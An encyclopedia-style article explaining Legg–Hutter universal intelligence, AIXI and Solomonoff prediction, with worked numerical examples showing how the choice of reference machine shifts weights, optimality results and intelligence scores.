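# Legg–Hutter universal intelligence and its dependence on the reference machine

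## Agents, environments and the length of programs

Legg–Hutter universal intelligence is a mathematical measure of how well an agent achieves goals across all the environments that a computer could simulate. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed it in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). The measure adds up the agent's rewards and gives more weight to simpler environments, meaning those that shorter programs can describe. Program length depends on the computer that runs the program, so an agent's score depends on which computer is chosen. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter proved that, for any agent that a program can run, some choice of computer brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

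The measure takes its model of how an agent acts from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies learning from reward, and its notion of simplicity from algorithmic information theory, which studies the lengths of programs.

### The loop of action, observation and reward

At each step, an agent sends an action to an environment, which sends back an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how good the agent's current situation is. The history is the record of everything both have sent so far. Legg and Hutter express goals through reward because it needs no shared language, just as a trainer can condition a dog with treats. Whoever specifies the environment sets the goal by specifying when rewards arrive.

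A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history. If the rule involves chance, it gives a probability for each action. The theory identifies an agent with its policy, regardless of how the agent arrives at its actions. An environment, written μ or ν, is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward for every history and latest action. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016), like the rest of the theory described here, allows both rules to depend on the whole history. Most research on reinforcement learning instead assumes that the latest observation contains everything relevant, as a chess position nearly does.

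Legg and Hutter illustrate the set-up with a game. Two coins are tossed, and before they settle the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show. The guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation, and the reward is 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. With fair coins the best policy is to always guess 1, which is right half the time, while 0 and 2 are each right a quarter of the time. If both coins land heads more than two times in three, guessing 2 becomes better. If the coins' biases are unknown, a good policy has to count results and adjust its guesses.

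The value of a policy in an environment is the total reward that the policy can expect there. An infinite sum of rewards may have no finite total, so the usual remedy is to discount: a reward i steps ahead counts for γ^i of its face value, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Dividing by the sum of all the discounts keeps the result between 0 and 1:

V = (γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …) / (γ + γ² + γ³ + …)

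Suppose γ is 1/2 and the rewards are 1, 0, 1 and then 0 forever. The numerator is 1/2 + 0 + 1/8 = 5/8, the denominator is 1, and the value is 5/8. When chance is involved, the value is the average of this quantity over all possible histories, weighted by their probabilities. In the game with fair coins, always guessing 1 has a value of 1/2.

The choice of discount can change which of two policies is better. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle with one that explores for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 per cycle on average, and then earns 1.0 per cycle. With γ = 0.95, the first agent's value is about 0.9 and the second's about 0.21, because an agent with that discount hardly looks beyond 20 cycles. With γ = 0.999, the second agent has the higher value, at about 0.94. Legg and Hutter did not want such a free parameter in a definition of intelligence, so they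 admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1 and use the undiscounted expected total. Leike and Hutter instead fix a discount in advance. Value lies between 0 and 1 under either convention.

### Program length and the reference machine

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a finite table of rules for reading and writing symbols on an unlimited tape. A universal Turing machine can imitate every other Turing machine, given the right program, much as a laptop can run an emulator for an old games console. The reference machine, written U, is the universal Turing machine chosen for measuring program lengths.

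The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the reference machine print x and stop:

K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can loop a trillion times and print a 0 on each pass. Writing down the number one trillion takes about 40 bits, and the loop adds a little more. A string of a trillion coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n−10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program that saves more than ten bits. For nearly all long strings, the shortest program amounts to a copy of the string. No algorithm can compute K for every string, which limits K's practical use, but the definition is exact once U is fixed.

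Another machine would give other lengths. The invariance theorem limits how much they can differ, and its proof takes only a translator program. Let U and U′ be two universal machines. Since U′ is universal, some program q makes U′ imitate U. Now take the shortest program p that prints x on U. If U′ receives q followed by p, it imitates U running p, and so it prints x. This gives

K on U′ ≤ K on U + length of q

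and a translator in the opposite direction gives the same inequality with the machines exchanged. The two complexities of x differ by at most c bits, where c is the length of the longer translator. Neither translator depends on x, so the same c serves for every object.

The invariance theorem does not limit the size of the constant c. Legg and Hutter expect c to be small "for reasonable universal Turing machines", but this depends heavily on which machines count as reasonable. Given any universal machine U and a string of a million random bits, one can build a new machine that prints the string when its program is the single bit 0. When its program begins with 1, the new machine runs the remaining bits as U would. The new machine is therefore universal, and each of U's programs is only one bit longer on it. But the complexity of the string falls from about a million bits on U to one bit on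 the new machine, so the theorem holds for this pair only with a constant of about a million.

### Weights for every environment

Many hypotheses can fit an agent's observations of an unfamiliar environment equally well. Legg and Hutter give the example of the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. The rule 2k continues it with 10, but the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits all four numbers and continues them with 58. People choose 10 because they prefer the simpler rule, a preference known as Occam's razor. Turning that preference into numbers means giving each environment a weight. The weights cannot all be equal, because equal positive weights on infinitely many environments would add up to infinity.

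Each environment ν gets the weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the complexity of its position in a computer-generated list of the environments. Each additional bit of program length halves the weight, so an environment that needs 20 more bits than another gets about a millionth of the weight. If a c-bit program translates between two reference machines, switching machines can change a weight by a factor of up to 2^c.

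These weights add up to at most 1. No program for the machine is the beginning of another, so the machine can detect where each program ends. If each bit of input is chosen by tossing a fair coin, the chance of producing a given program of n bits is 2^(−n). The tosses can produce only one complete program, so the chances for all programs add up to at most 1. Each environment's weight is the chance of producing its shortest program, so the sum of the weights has the same limit.

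A universal prior is any weighting that gives every environment in the class a positive weight, with a total of at most 1. The weights 2^(−K) are the standard case. Averaging all the environments with these weights produces a single environment, the universal mixture, written ξ:

ξ(percepts given actions) = sum over all ν of w(ν) × ν(percepts given actions)

A percept is an observation together with its reward. As a history unfolds, environments that gave it a low probability lose weight in the mixture, and the weight of those that ruled it out drops to zero. This works even if the weights sum to less than 1. If two environments have weights of 1/2 and 1/4, the first counts twice as much as the second, and rescaling the weights to 2/3 and 1/3 doesn't change that ratio. One can treat the missing 1/4 as the weight of an environment that ends before it produces anything.

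The class also includes environments that stop producing symbols. Some programs print a string and then halt, and others run forever without printing another symbol. Suppose that, after some history, the next symbol is 0 with probability 0.5 and 1 with probability 0.4, and that with probability 0.1 nothing more arrives. The probabilities of the possible continuations then add up to only 0.9. A rule that permits such shortfalls is a semimeasure. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, rescales the probabilities at every step so that they add up to 1. Leike and Hutter leave the shortfall, and the missing probability contributes no reward. They mention that it can be read as the chance that the environment ends or the agent dies, but regard semimeasures as "primarily a technical trick". The trick is useful because a computer can list all the semimeasures of the relevant kind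 by listing all machines, whereas no algorithm can pick out exactly the machines that never stop producing symbols.

### Why the machine matters little for prediction

The mathematician Ray Solomonoff introduced this kind of mixture in 1964 for a task without actions, in which a predictor watches a sequence of symbols and guesses each one before it appears. Solomonoff prediction bases its guesses on the universal mixture. The version considered here always guesses the symbol with the highest probability under the mixture.

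For example, a predictor might learn from a mixture of three candidate sources: "all zeros" with weight 1/2, "all ones" with weight 1/4 and "alternate 0 and 1" with weight 1/8. If the true source is the alternating one, the predictor first guesses 0 and is right, which eliminates "all ones". It guesses 0 again, because "all zeros" still outweighs the alternating source by four to one, but is wrong, which eliminates "all zeros". Only the true source remains, so the predictor makes no further mistakes.

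The general argument, which Leike sets out in a few lines, follows the probability that the mixture gives to the sequence so far. This probability starts at 1 or less. Whenever the predictor guesses wrongly, the mixture had given the correct symbol a probability of at most 1/2, since some other symbol had at least as much. Each error at least halves the running probability. But the true source is part of the mixture, and a deterministic source gives its own sequence probability 1, so the running probability can never fall below the source's weight, 2^(−K). Starting from 1, one can halve at most K times before reaching that floor. The predictor makes at most K errors over the whole infinite sequence. (Leike's theorem for general sources gives a slightly looser figure, about 1.4 times the program length.)

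By the invariance theorem, the source's complexity on another machine is at most K + c, so the predictor makes at most K + c errors. If the source takes 100 bits to describe and the translator takes 500, the predictor makes at most 600 errors, however long the sequence is.

There is no such limit on the total for random sources, because even a predictor that knows the true probabilities will sometimes guess wrongly. Solomonoff showed in 1978 that the mixture's probabilities nevertheless converge to the true ones. The expected sum of the squared differences between them is at most about 0.35 times the complexity of the source, plus a constant. The result assumes only that some program can compute the source's probabilities. Rathmanner and Hutter consider this a very weak assumption in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011).

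Hutter works out what this means for a gambler. A dealer has two dice, one with four black faces and two white, the other with the colours reversed, and chooses between them by a fixed rule that the gambler does not know. Each round costs $3, and a correct guess of the colour returns $5. Someone who knew the rule would guess wrongly a third of the time and earn 33 cents a round on average. A gambler using Solomonoff prediction has to learn the rule, and by Hutter's bound can expect to be in profit after roughly 230 rounds for each bit of the rule's complexity, ignoring a constant. Switching to another reference machine with a 100-bit translator would add at most about 23,000 rounds to that estimate, and the gambler would still end up in profit.

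The protection applies only in the long run. If c is a million, the bound guarantees nothing about the first million guesses. Leike accepts that the constant can rule out any finite-time guarantee that holds on all machines, but notes that Solomonoff prediction eventually succeeds "even for terrible choices" of machine.

### From predicting to acting

In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), an early work on acting agents, Hutter introduced AIXI, an agent that chooses its actions to maximise expected reward in the universal mixture. He remarked that the model "(slightly) depends" on the choice of universal machine, because program length is defined only up to an additive constant. Twelve years later, the theory of acting was still less developed than the theory of prediction. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter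 called the problem of prediction in environments that do not react to the predictor "essentially closed", but wished for stronger optimality results for AIXI.

The halving argument requires a learner to see the correct symbol after every guess, so that it can discard every source that favoured something else. A predictor gets this feedback, but an agent may learn only that its action earned nothing. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives the example of a sequence that repeats one unknown symbol forever. A predictor knows the symbol after seeing it once. If the only feedback is a reward for a correct guess, the learner has to try the possible symbols one by one, and there are about a million 20-bit symbols. For such problems the bound on errors can grow like 2^K instead of K. A change of machine that adds 20 bits to K then multiplies the bound by about a million,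 whereas in prediction it would add 20 errors to the bound.

Actions can also be irreversible. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner repeatedly points to a $10 note and asks "Yes or No?", and hands over the note whenever the player answers yes. But if the player answers yes in the thirteenth round, the questioner shoots the player. The evidence from the first twelve rounds favoured answering yes, and the player cannot use the result of the thirteenth to make better choices later.

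Even without such traps, an agent gathers evidence mainly about the actions it takes. Leike shows that an agent using the mixture learns to estimate the value of its own policy correctly, but in general not the value of actions it never takes. If the reference machine gives a large weight to environments in which an action that is actually harmless would be disastrous, the agent may avoid that action forever and never learn that it is harmless. A predictor with an unfavourable reference machine makes at most c additional errors. This leaves open whether any fixed limit of this kind protects an agent whose reference machine leads it to avoid the better action from the start.

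## 2000–2005: AIXI, an agent that plans over every computable environment

AIXI combines two older theories, sequential decision theory and Solomonoff prediction. Sequential decision theory gives a formula for the best action when the agent already knows the environment's probabilities, like a blackjack player who knows the composition of the deck. Solomonoff prediction works with an unknown source but doesn't involve taking actions. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter kept the decision-theoretic formula and replaced the known environment with the universal mixture.

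### The equation

Suppose the agent lives for m steps. In the compact version that Hutter gave in 2012, AIXI's action at step k is

a_k = argmax(a_k) Σ(e_k) max(a_k+1) Σ(e_k+1) … max(a_m) Σ(e_m) [r_k + … + r_m] × W

W = sum of 2^(−length of q) over all programs q with U(q, a₁…a_m) = e₁…e_m

Here a is an action, e is a percept, and r is the reward that the percept contains. The equation is easiest to read from the right.

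Each program q represents an environment. The reference machine U runs q, feeds it the agent's actions and prints percepts in return. W adds up the weights of all programs that respond to these actions with exactly these percepts. AIXI learns only by excluding programs that would have printed anything different from the first k−1 percepts, which the agent has already seen. Although every q is deterministic, the sum also covers random environments. For example, a fair coin corresponds to equal weights on programs that print heads and programs that print tails. Hutter showed that this sum agrees, up to a constant factor, with the mixture of probabilistic environments weighted by 2^(−K).

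The expression in square brackets is the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life. Multiplying it by W and summing over percepts gives a weighted sum of the reward over possible futures. Dividing by the total weight of all programs that still fit the past would turn this sum into an average, but that weight is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which action is best.

AIXI's formula has a max for each action by the agent and a Σ for each response from the environment, in the order they occur. Each later max is inside the earlier sums, so a later action can depend on what the agent has seen by then. Chess programs similarly alternate between their own best move and the opponent's best reply, but AIXI averages over the environment's possible responses.

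The equation needs either a lifetime m or a discount. Hutter called this choice of horizon the "only significant arbitrariness" in the model and grouped the reference machine with the "unimportant details".

### Two steps with two candidate environments

A small invented example illustrates the equation. An agent acts for two steps, pressing either a white or a black button at each. The white button always gives a reward of 0.5. The black button gives a reward of either 1 or 0: the probability of 1 is 0.9 in environment A and 0.1 in environment B. The agent assigns A a weight of 0.4 and B a weight of 0.6. Pressing black first splits these weights as follows.

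| Black button pays | Weight from A | Weight from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | 0.58 |

If the button pays 1, only the first row survives. A's share of the weight rises from 0.4 to 0.36/0.42, or about 0.86. A second press of black is then worth about 0.79, so the agent presses it again. If the button pays 0, A's share falls to about 0.07, black is worth only about 0.16, and the agent switches to white for 0.5. The expected total from starting with black is

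0.42 + 0.42 × 0.79 + 0.58 × 0.5 ≈ 1.04

White gives the same reward in both environments, so starting with white leaves the weights at 0.4 and 0.6. The best second press is white again, for a total of 1.00. AIXI therefore presses black first, even though black has the lower expected reward on that step.

Starting with black has an advantage here because max and Σ alternate, so the agent chooses its second press after seeing the result of the first. If it had to fix both presses in advance, its best plan would be white twice, worth 1.00, compared with 0.92 for black then white and 0.84 for black twice. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that AIXI explores only when it expects the information to be useful, unlike agents that receive a bonus for novelty.

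If a different reference machine gives A a weight of 0.3 and B a weight of 0.7, starting with black is worth 0.92, so AIXI presses white twice. If A is the true environment, AIXI collects 1.00, whereas pressing black twice would have earned 1.80 on average. AIXI cannot discover the mistake from its observations, because both environments gave them probability 1. The odds of A differ between the two machines by a factor of about 1.6, less than the factor of 2 that one bit of program length makes.

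### Ranking agents by expected reward

Hutter used the same expected reward to compare agents. His intelligence order relation ranks a policy π at least as high as a policy π′ if π can expect at least as much future reward as π′ in the universal mixture, whatever the history so far:

π ⪰ π′ if V_ξ(π after h) ≥ V_ξ(π′ after h) for every history h

Many pairs of policies remain unranked because each does better than the other after some histories. But AIXI by definition maximises this expected reward after every history, so no policy ranks above it. Another policy can still earn more in a particular environment. In the example, a policy that always presses white earns more than AIXI if B is the true environment. *From AGI to ASI* describes AIXI as optimal on average under the universal prior.

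Hutter said the relation had no parameter except the horizon, and believed it captured the intuitive meaning of intelligence. He recognised that this belief needed support. A proof that the relation reliably orders agents by intelligence would prove that AIXI is optimal. The buttons show how the ordering depends on the machine. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, no policy that starts with white can be at the top, and with 0.3 and 0.7, no policy that starts with black can. The 2007 score is a single number, the same expected reward taken at the start of the agent's life.

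### What Hutter proved about AIXI

In sequence prediction, a single predictor does nearly as well as one that knows the source, whatever the source is. Hutter used two simple environments to show that there is no such guarantee for agents that act. In both, the first action leads either to "heaven", with a reward of 1 forever, or to "hell", with a reward of 0 forever. The environments are identical except that the action leading to heaven in one leads to hell in the other, so no policy does well in both.

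Optimality therefore had to mean something weaker. Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002) proved three properties of any policy that maximises expected reward in a mixture of environments. AIXI is the case where the mixture contains every computable environment.

AIXI is **Pareto optimal**, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. A policy's value in the mixture is the weighted sum of its values in the separate environments, and AIXI maximizes this sum. A rival that never did worse and did better in at least one environment would have a higher sum, which is impossible. The proof works for any positive weights, so it gives no reason to prefer one reference machine to another. Hutter regarded Pareto optimality as a minimum requirement, but Leike and Hutter proved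 in 2015 that every policy meets it in the class of all computable environments.

**Balanced Pareto optimality** also limits trade-offs. A rival may beat AIXI in some environments, but its weighted gains there cannot exceed its weighted losses elsewhere. If a rival's only loss is 0.0005, in an environment of complexity 10, it could gain at most 0.512 in an environment of complexity 20, which has about a thousandth of the weight, or about 0.000016 in one of complexity 5. A small loss in a simple environment can thus allow a large gain in a complex one, and the reference machine determines how large, because it sets the weights.

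The third property concerns what Hutter called **self-optimizing** policies, which eventually earn as much reward per step, in every environment of a class, as an agent that knew the environment from the start. He proved that if such a policy exists for a class, then the policy that maximises expected reward in a mixture over that class is also self-optimizing.

His example was the class of ergodic Markov decision processes. In these environments the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action, and the agent can always get back to any situation, so no mistake is permanent. A crude policy succeeds there. It acts at random at first, estimates the environment's probabilities from the results, and then follows the best plan for those estimates. If its lifetime is a million steps, it might act at random for about 10,000 of them. It then loses at most 1% of the possible reward,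 and its estimates have errors of roughly 1%, ignoring constants. Both percentages shrink towards zero as the lifetime grows. The result also holds for discounted rewards if the agent looks further ahead as time passes. The usual discount γ^i does not make it do this.

The self-optimizing theorem does not apply to AIXI itself, because the class of all computable environments contains the heaven-and-hell pair, so no policy meets the theorem's condition. In 2012 Hutter accordingly credited the self-optimizing property to "a variant" of AIXI. Even where the condition holds, the bound on the agent's shortfall in an environment of weight w contains a factor of 1/w, which doubles with each additional bit of the environment's complexity. The shortfall still vanishes in the limit, but in a complex environment the guarantee may take a very long time to become useful.

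Hutter had already proved in 2000 that AIXI's predictions converge along the history that its actions produce. Solomonoff's argument carries over almost unchanged when the actions are treated as given inputs, and it yields the same bound on the squared errors. But the theorem holds even for an agent that presses the white button forever and learns nothing about the black one. Hutter noticed this gap and showed that it would close if errors about untaken actions shrank along with errors about taken ones. He conceded that some relevant environments do not satisfy this condition.

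### Why no program can compute AIXI

Calculating W exactly requires knowing which programs print the observed percepts, but no general method can distinguish a program that will never print the next symbol from one that is just slow. Running more programs for longer raises the estimate of W towards its true value, but one never knows whether the estimate is close enough.

A quantity is limit-computable, a weaker condition than being computable, if a program can keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right one. Hutter still described AIXI with a fixed lifetime as limit-computable in 2012, but *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proved that AIXI is not even limit-computable. One difficulty is that when two actions are equally good, the estimates of their values can keep changing order forever, so the program's choice never settles. An agent that accepts any action within a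 small margin ε of the best can ignore these changes, and the paper constructs a limit-computable version of AIXI that is optimal to within ε.

Hutter had also proposed a fully computable substitute for AIXI in 2000. It considers only policies whose programs have at most l bits and take at most t units of time per step, and it needs on the order of t × 2^l units per step. For a limit of 100 bits, that is about 10^30 times the time allowed for a single policy. More practical approximations replace the set of all programs with a much smaller set of models. Hutter reported that one of them, MC-AIXI-CTW, learned to play noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and a version of Pacman by trial and error, without being told the rules.

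### When AIXI stops exploring

Hutter expected AIXI to have a stronger property than those he had proved. Once an early mistake has shut an agent out of heaven, it seems unfair to keep comparing it with an agent that got there. He proposed comparing each of AIXI's choices with what a fully informed agent would choose in the same situation, so that a wrong first action counts as one error. In 2000 he claimed that, by this standard, AIXI's share of wrong decisions falls to zero in every relevant environment.

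*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives two precise versions of this idea. Both measure the gap between the agent's value and the best value still attainable from its current position. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap shrinks to zero in every environment of the class, and weakly so if the gap's average over time does. A weakly optimal agent can keep making mistakes forever, as long as they become rare. In his book on AIXI, Hutter had conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010, for AIXI and for every other Bayesian agent with a fixed prior.

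Orseau's proof relies on the fact that AIXI eventually stops exploring. An experiment reduces reward now and increases later reward only in some of the environments that still fit the history. Once those environments have too little weight, the expected gain is smaller than the loss, so AIXI doesn't run the experiment. It then receives no evidence that could raise their weight, as happened to the agent that gave A a weight of 0.3.

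Lattimore and Hutter proved that no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal under any computable discount. In an environment they used for the proof, the action "up" always gives a reward of 1/2. The action "down" gives 0, but from some late step onwards, once the agent has chosen it enough times in a row, each further "down" gives 1. An agent that has stopped trying long runs of "down" sees exactly what it would see if the higher reward did not exist, so it can miss that reward.

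Lattimore and Hutter also showed that no computable policy is even weakly optimal, because one can write an environment that simulates the policy and gives a reward of 1 only for doing something else. This argument does not apply to AIXI, which is incomputable, but AIXI is not weakly optimal either. For the usual discount γ^i, they constructed an incomputable policy that is weakly optimal in every deterministic computable environment. It resembles AIXI but keeps exploring forever, in bursts that become longer and rarer. They expected that AIXI would also become weakly optimal with a similar exploration component.

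Exploring forever is dangerous if the environment contains traps. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* concedes that an agent stuck in hell counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from there. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) argues that the exploration needed for asymptotic optimality dooms an agent in environments with such traps. AIXI may avoid a trap by ceasing to explore. The journal version of Orseau's result, *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), accordingly calls AIXI's behaviour "still the most rational one", even though it is suboptimal in some environments. That judgement takes the agent's prior as given, and the prior depends on the reference machine.

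## 2005–2007: A single score for the intelligence of any agent

Hutter's order relation leaves two agents unranked whenever each does better than the other after some history. Comparing any two agents requires a numerical score. Hutter and Shane Legg, a colleague at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, proposed such a score in a two-page paper in 2005 and gave the full argument for it in 2007.

Legg and Hutter (2005), in *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents*, started from what psychologists mean by intelligence rather than from AIXI. The 2007 paper quotes ten of the psychologists' definitions, which mention adapting to new situations, profiting from experience and dealing effectively with the environment. Legg and Hutter noticed that all ten describe an individual who interacts with something external, has some aim there, and does not fully know the situation in advance.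 They summarized the definitions in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

The summary does not mention reasoning, planning or memory. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of such capacities, so an agent with different capacities can also be intelligent. They also wanted an absolute scale. IQ compares a person with a population whose average is set at 100, but machines may differ by orders of magnitude, and their population keeps changing.

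The reaction was mostly friendly. In a French magazine article, *Measuring the intelligence of a machine*, Fievet (2005) quoted Legg as saying that some critics believed no formula could define intelligence. This was still the most common criticism in 2007. Either Legg or Hutter had chased one such critic out of a conference centre and down the street, begging for an explanation.

### Goals, time and the class of environments

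An agent without a goal might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but nobody could observe it. Building a goal into the agent would limit each agent to one goal, and explaining a goal in words requires language. Legg and Hutter therefore use reward to give the agent a goal, although later authors objected that reward is only one way to represent a goal. The agent also has to discover what earns reward before it can pursue it, so a low score may mean that it never understood the task, a problem psychologists know from experiments with animals.

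Psychologists disagree about whether a child, who learns fast but knows little, is as intelligent as an adult. Legg and Hutter argue that an agent needs experience to solve a problem immediately, but may solve it eventually just by trying a vast number of solutions. They want to measure how quickly an agent learns, so the score must account for when rewards arrive.

Discounting future rewards keeps their total finite, but no fixed discount makes an agent look far enough ahead for every task. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. Legg and Hutter considered weighting the reward in cycle i by 1/i², which makes an agent look ahead in proportion to its age. They instead limited the total reward to 1, which is simpler and allows time preference to differ between environments. One environment might give a reward of 1/2 for success in the first cycle, 1/4 in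 the second and so on, while another gives 1 for success at any time.

Some critics accepted this limit for an artificial game but found it strange as a rule for the universe. Legg and Hutter replied that reward is an interpretation of the world's state. In a more accurate model, a separate goal system would assign rewards within the limit, but they include this system in the environment for convenience. They do not give the agent control of its own rewards because the perfect agent would then give itself the maximum reward, which they compare to taking drugs.

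The score covers only environments whose probabilities a program can compute. Without that restriction there would be uncountably many environments. Most would have no finite description, so no computer could run them as tests, and most would have too little structure for an agent to learn anything. The environments can still involve chance, such as the tosses of a fair coin, because a program can compute that each side has a probability of 1/2 even though it cannot predict the tosses.

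Legg and Hutter consider the objection that the real world may not be computable. They answer that no known physical law, including those of quantum theory, is incomputable in this sense. If physicists found an incomputable law, it would probably lead to a new model of computation, which could be the basis for a new definition of intelligence.

### Rewarding good inference

The game with the $10 notes, where saying yes is fatal in the thirteenth round, shows why the score needs weights that favour simplicity. A player not smart enough to notice that yes earns money might say no in that round and survive by "dumb luck". Legg and Hutter regard yes as the intelligent answer given what the player knows. They want a score that rewards such choices on average, even if those choices sometimes end badly.

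Suppose each of the game's twenty notes is worth a reward of 0.05, for a total of 1, and the game also has an honest version in which nobody has a gun. A player who always says yes earns 1.00 in the honest game and 0.60 in the lethal one. A player who says no only in the thirteenth round earns 0.95 in both. Compared with that player, the one who always says yes gains 0.05 in the honest game and loses 0.35 in the lethal one, and so has the higher weighted total if the honest game has more than seven times the weight of the lethal one.

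The program for the lethal game contains everything in the honest game's program plus the rule about the thirteenth round. If that rule takes at least three bits, the honest game has at least eight times the weight of the lethal game, and writing 13 in binary alone takes four bits. But on a reference machine with the rule built in, the lethal game could have the shorter program, and the player who says no in the thirteenth round would score higher.

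Legg and Hutter point out that a complex environment can be easy. They imagine one in which actions and observations are related in complicated ways, but the reward is always the maximum whatever the agent does. An agent could hardly predict what it will observe next, yet doing nothing is a perfect policy. This complicates the case for weighting environments by difficulty, which might seem more natural because psychologists often describe intelligence as the ability to deal with complexity.

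They call a problem difficult if its simplest good solution is complex. But an agent applies Occam's razor to hypotheses about how the environment works, which it forms before it knows which solutions are good. The weights must therefore depend on the complexity of the environment if they are to reward agents for using the razor correctly.

Putting these choices together gives the universal intelligence score:

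Υ(π) = sum over all μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every computable environment μ whose total reward cannot exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that policy π can expect in μ, and measures how well the agent achieves its goal in μ. The sum covers a wide range of environments, and the factor 2^(−K(μ)) applies Occam's razor by giving simpler environments more weight. Since the weights add up to at most 1 and no value exceeds 1, every score lies between 0 and 1.

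The "no free lunch" theorem states that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems with equal weights. Some critics concluded from this that no agent can be more intelligent than another in general. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem does not apply to their measure, because it uses unequal weights.

### Ranking some simple agents

Legg and Hutter test the formula on a series of agents that most people could put in order without it.

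An agent that acts at random scores lowest among agents that aren't actively trying to do badly. It cannot exploit even the simplest regularity, but its score is above zero because some environments give rewards whatever the agent does.

Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, also scores very low. Its value is high in one environment, chess, but chess takes a fairly long program to describe and so has little weight. If that program is 300 bits longer than the one for some simple game, perfect play at chess adds no more to the score than an improvement of 2^(−300) in the simple game. Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, but Deep Blue would be useless until its programmers adapted it.

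The next agent, a basic table learner, records the average reward that followed each action for each observation. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the highest average, and otherwise it acts at random. Legg and Hutter place it above both the random agent and Deep Blue because almost every environment has some structure that such a table can exploit.

#### The alternating-action environment

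The basic learner misses some very simple patterns. In one of Legg and Hutter's environments, the agent can go up or down and observes nothing except its reward. If its latest action differs from the one before, cycle k pays 2^(−k), and otherwise it pays nothing. The environment sends the first signal, so the agent has taken two actions only by cycle 3. The most it can earn is

1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 + … = 1/4

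The table lists the expected totals for five agents. The two learners start with all estimates at zero, break ties at random, and act at random one time in ten.

| Agent | Expected total reward |
|---|---|
| Always alternates | 0.25 |
| Table learner that remembers its previous action | about 0.14 |
| Random agent | 0.125 |
| Basic table learner | about 0.09 |
| Always repeats the same action | 0 |

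The basic learner keeps only one average reward for "up" and one for "down". If it goes up and then down, it receives 1/8 and counts that reward toward the average for "down". It then keeps going down and receives nothing, except when a random action changes its direction. A learner that remembers its previous action can record that "down" is rewarded after "up" and "up" after "down", and it soon alternates nearly every time. Its advantage over the random agent is small because the first reward, which comes before it can have learned anything, is half of the total available.

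Legg and Hutter's agent with memory groups its experience by the last two actions, observations and rewards. It would learn this pattern more slowly than the basic learner, because it spreads the same experience over more entries. Legg and Hutter still rank it higher, arguing that it can adapt to every regularity the basic learner can, and to others.

#### The playground slide

Memory does not help an agent that considers only its next reward. In another environment, the agent is at the bottom of a playground slide and can rest or climb. Resting in cycle k gives a reward of 2^(−k−4). Climbing gives no reward, but in the next cycle the agent slides down regardless of the action it chooses, and sliding in cycle k gives a reward of 2^(−k).

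In the first two cycles, resting twice yields a reward of 1/32 + 1/64 = 3/64, and climbing and then sliding yields 0 + 1/4 = 16/64. The ratio is the same over an endless life, in which always resting yields a total of 1/16 and climbing at every opportunity yields 1/3.

An agent that maximises its next reward rests, because resting earns 1/32 and climbing earns 0. If it knows the rewards from the start but acts at random one time in ten, it sometimes climbs by accident and earns about 0.08. Legg and Hutter's last table learner adds up its estimates for the next two rewards, so it climbs once it knows about the slide. With the same share of random actions, it would earn about 0.32 if it knew about the slide from the start.

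A random agent earns 0.225 on the slide, nearly three times as much as the agent that looks only one step ahead. It also beats the basic learner in the alternating environment. Both environments have substantial weight because their descriptions are short, so they count against the claim that the basic learner outscores the random agent. Legg and Hutter expect other environments to outweigh such cases, which is plausible because repeating whatever was rewarded before is often a good idea. But they argue for the ranking informally and do not add up the weights. The total depends on the reference machine, as they acknowledge for scores in general.

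### The upper bound

AIXI has the highest possible score, because Υ is a policy's expected reward in the universal mixture, and AIXI is defined as the policy that maximises that expectation. Even AIXI scores below 1, since no policy can earn the full reward in both environments of a pair like Hutter's heaven and hell.

The score and AIXI come from the same weighted sum, so AIXI's top rank is not independent evidence that the score measures intelligence.

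Legg and Hutter did not know how high humans would score on this scale. People would do well in very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses, and a typical computable environment does not provide that kind of information. They thought some learning algorithms might score almost as high as humans.

AIXI starts with no experience, so *From AGI to ASI*, whose authors include Legg and Hutter, recommends comparing it with the architecture and training algorithm of today's AI systems, taken together. To compare AIXI with a trained system, one would first have to give it the same training data.

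### Limited resources and inner workings

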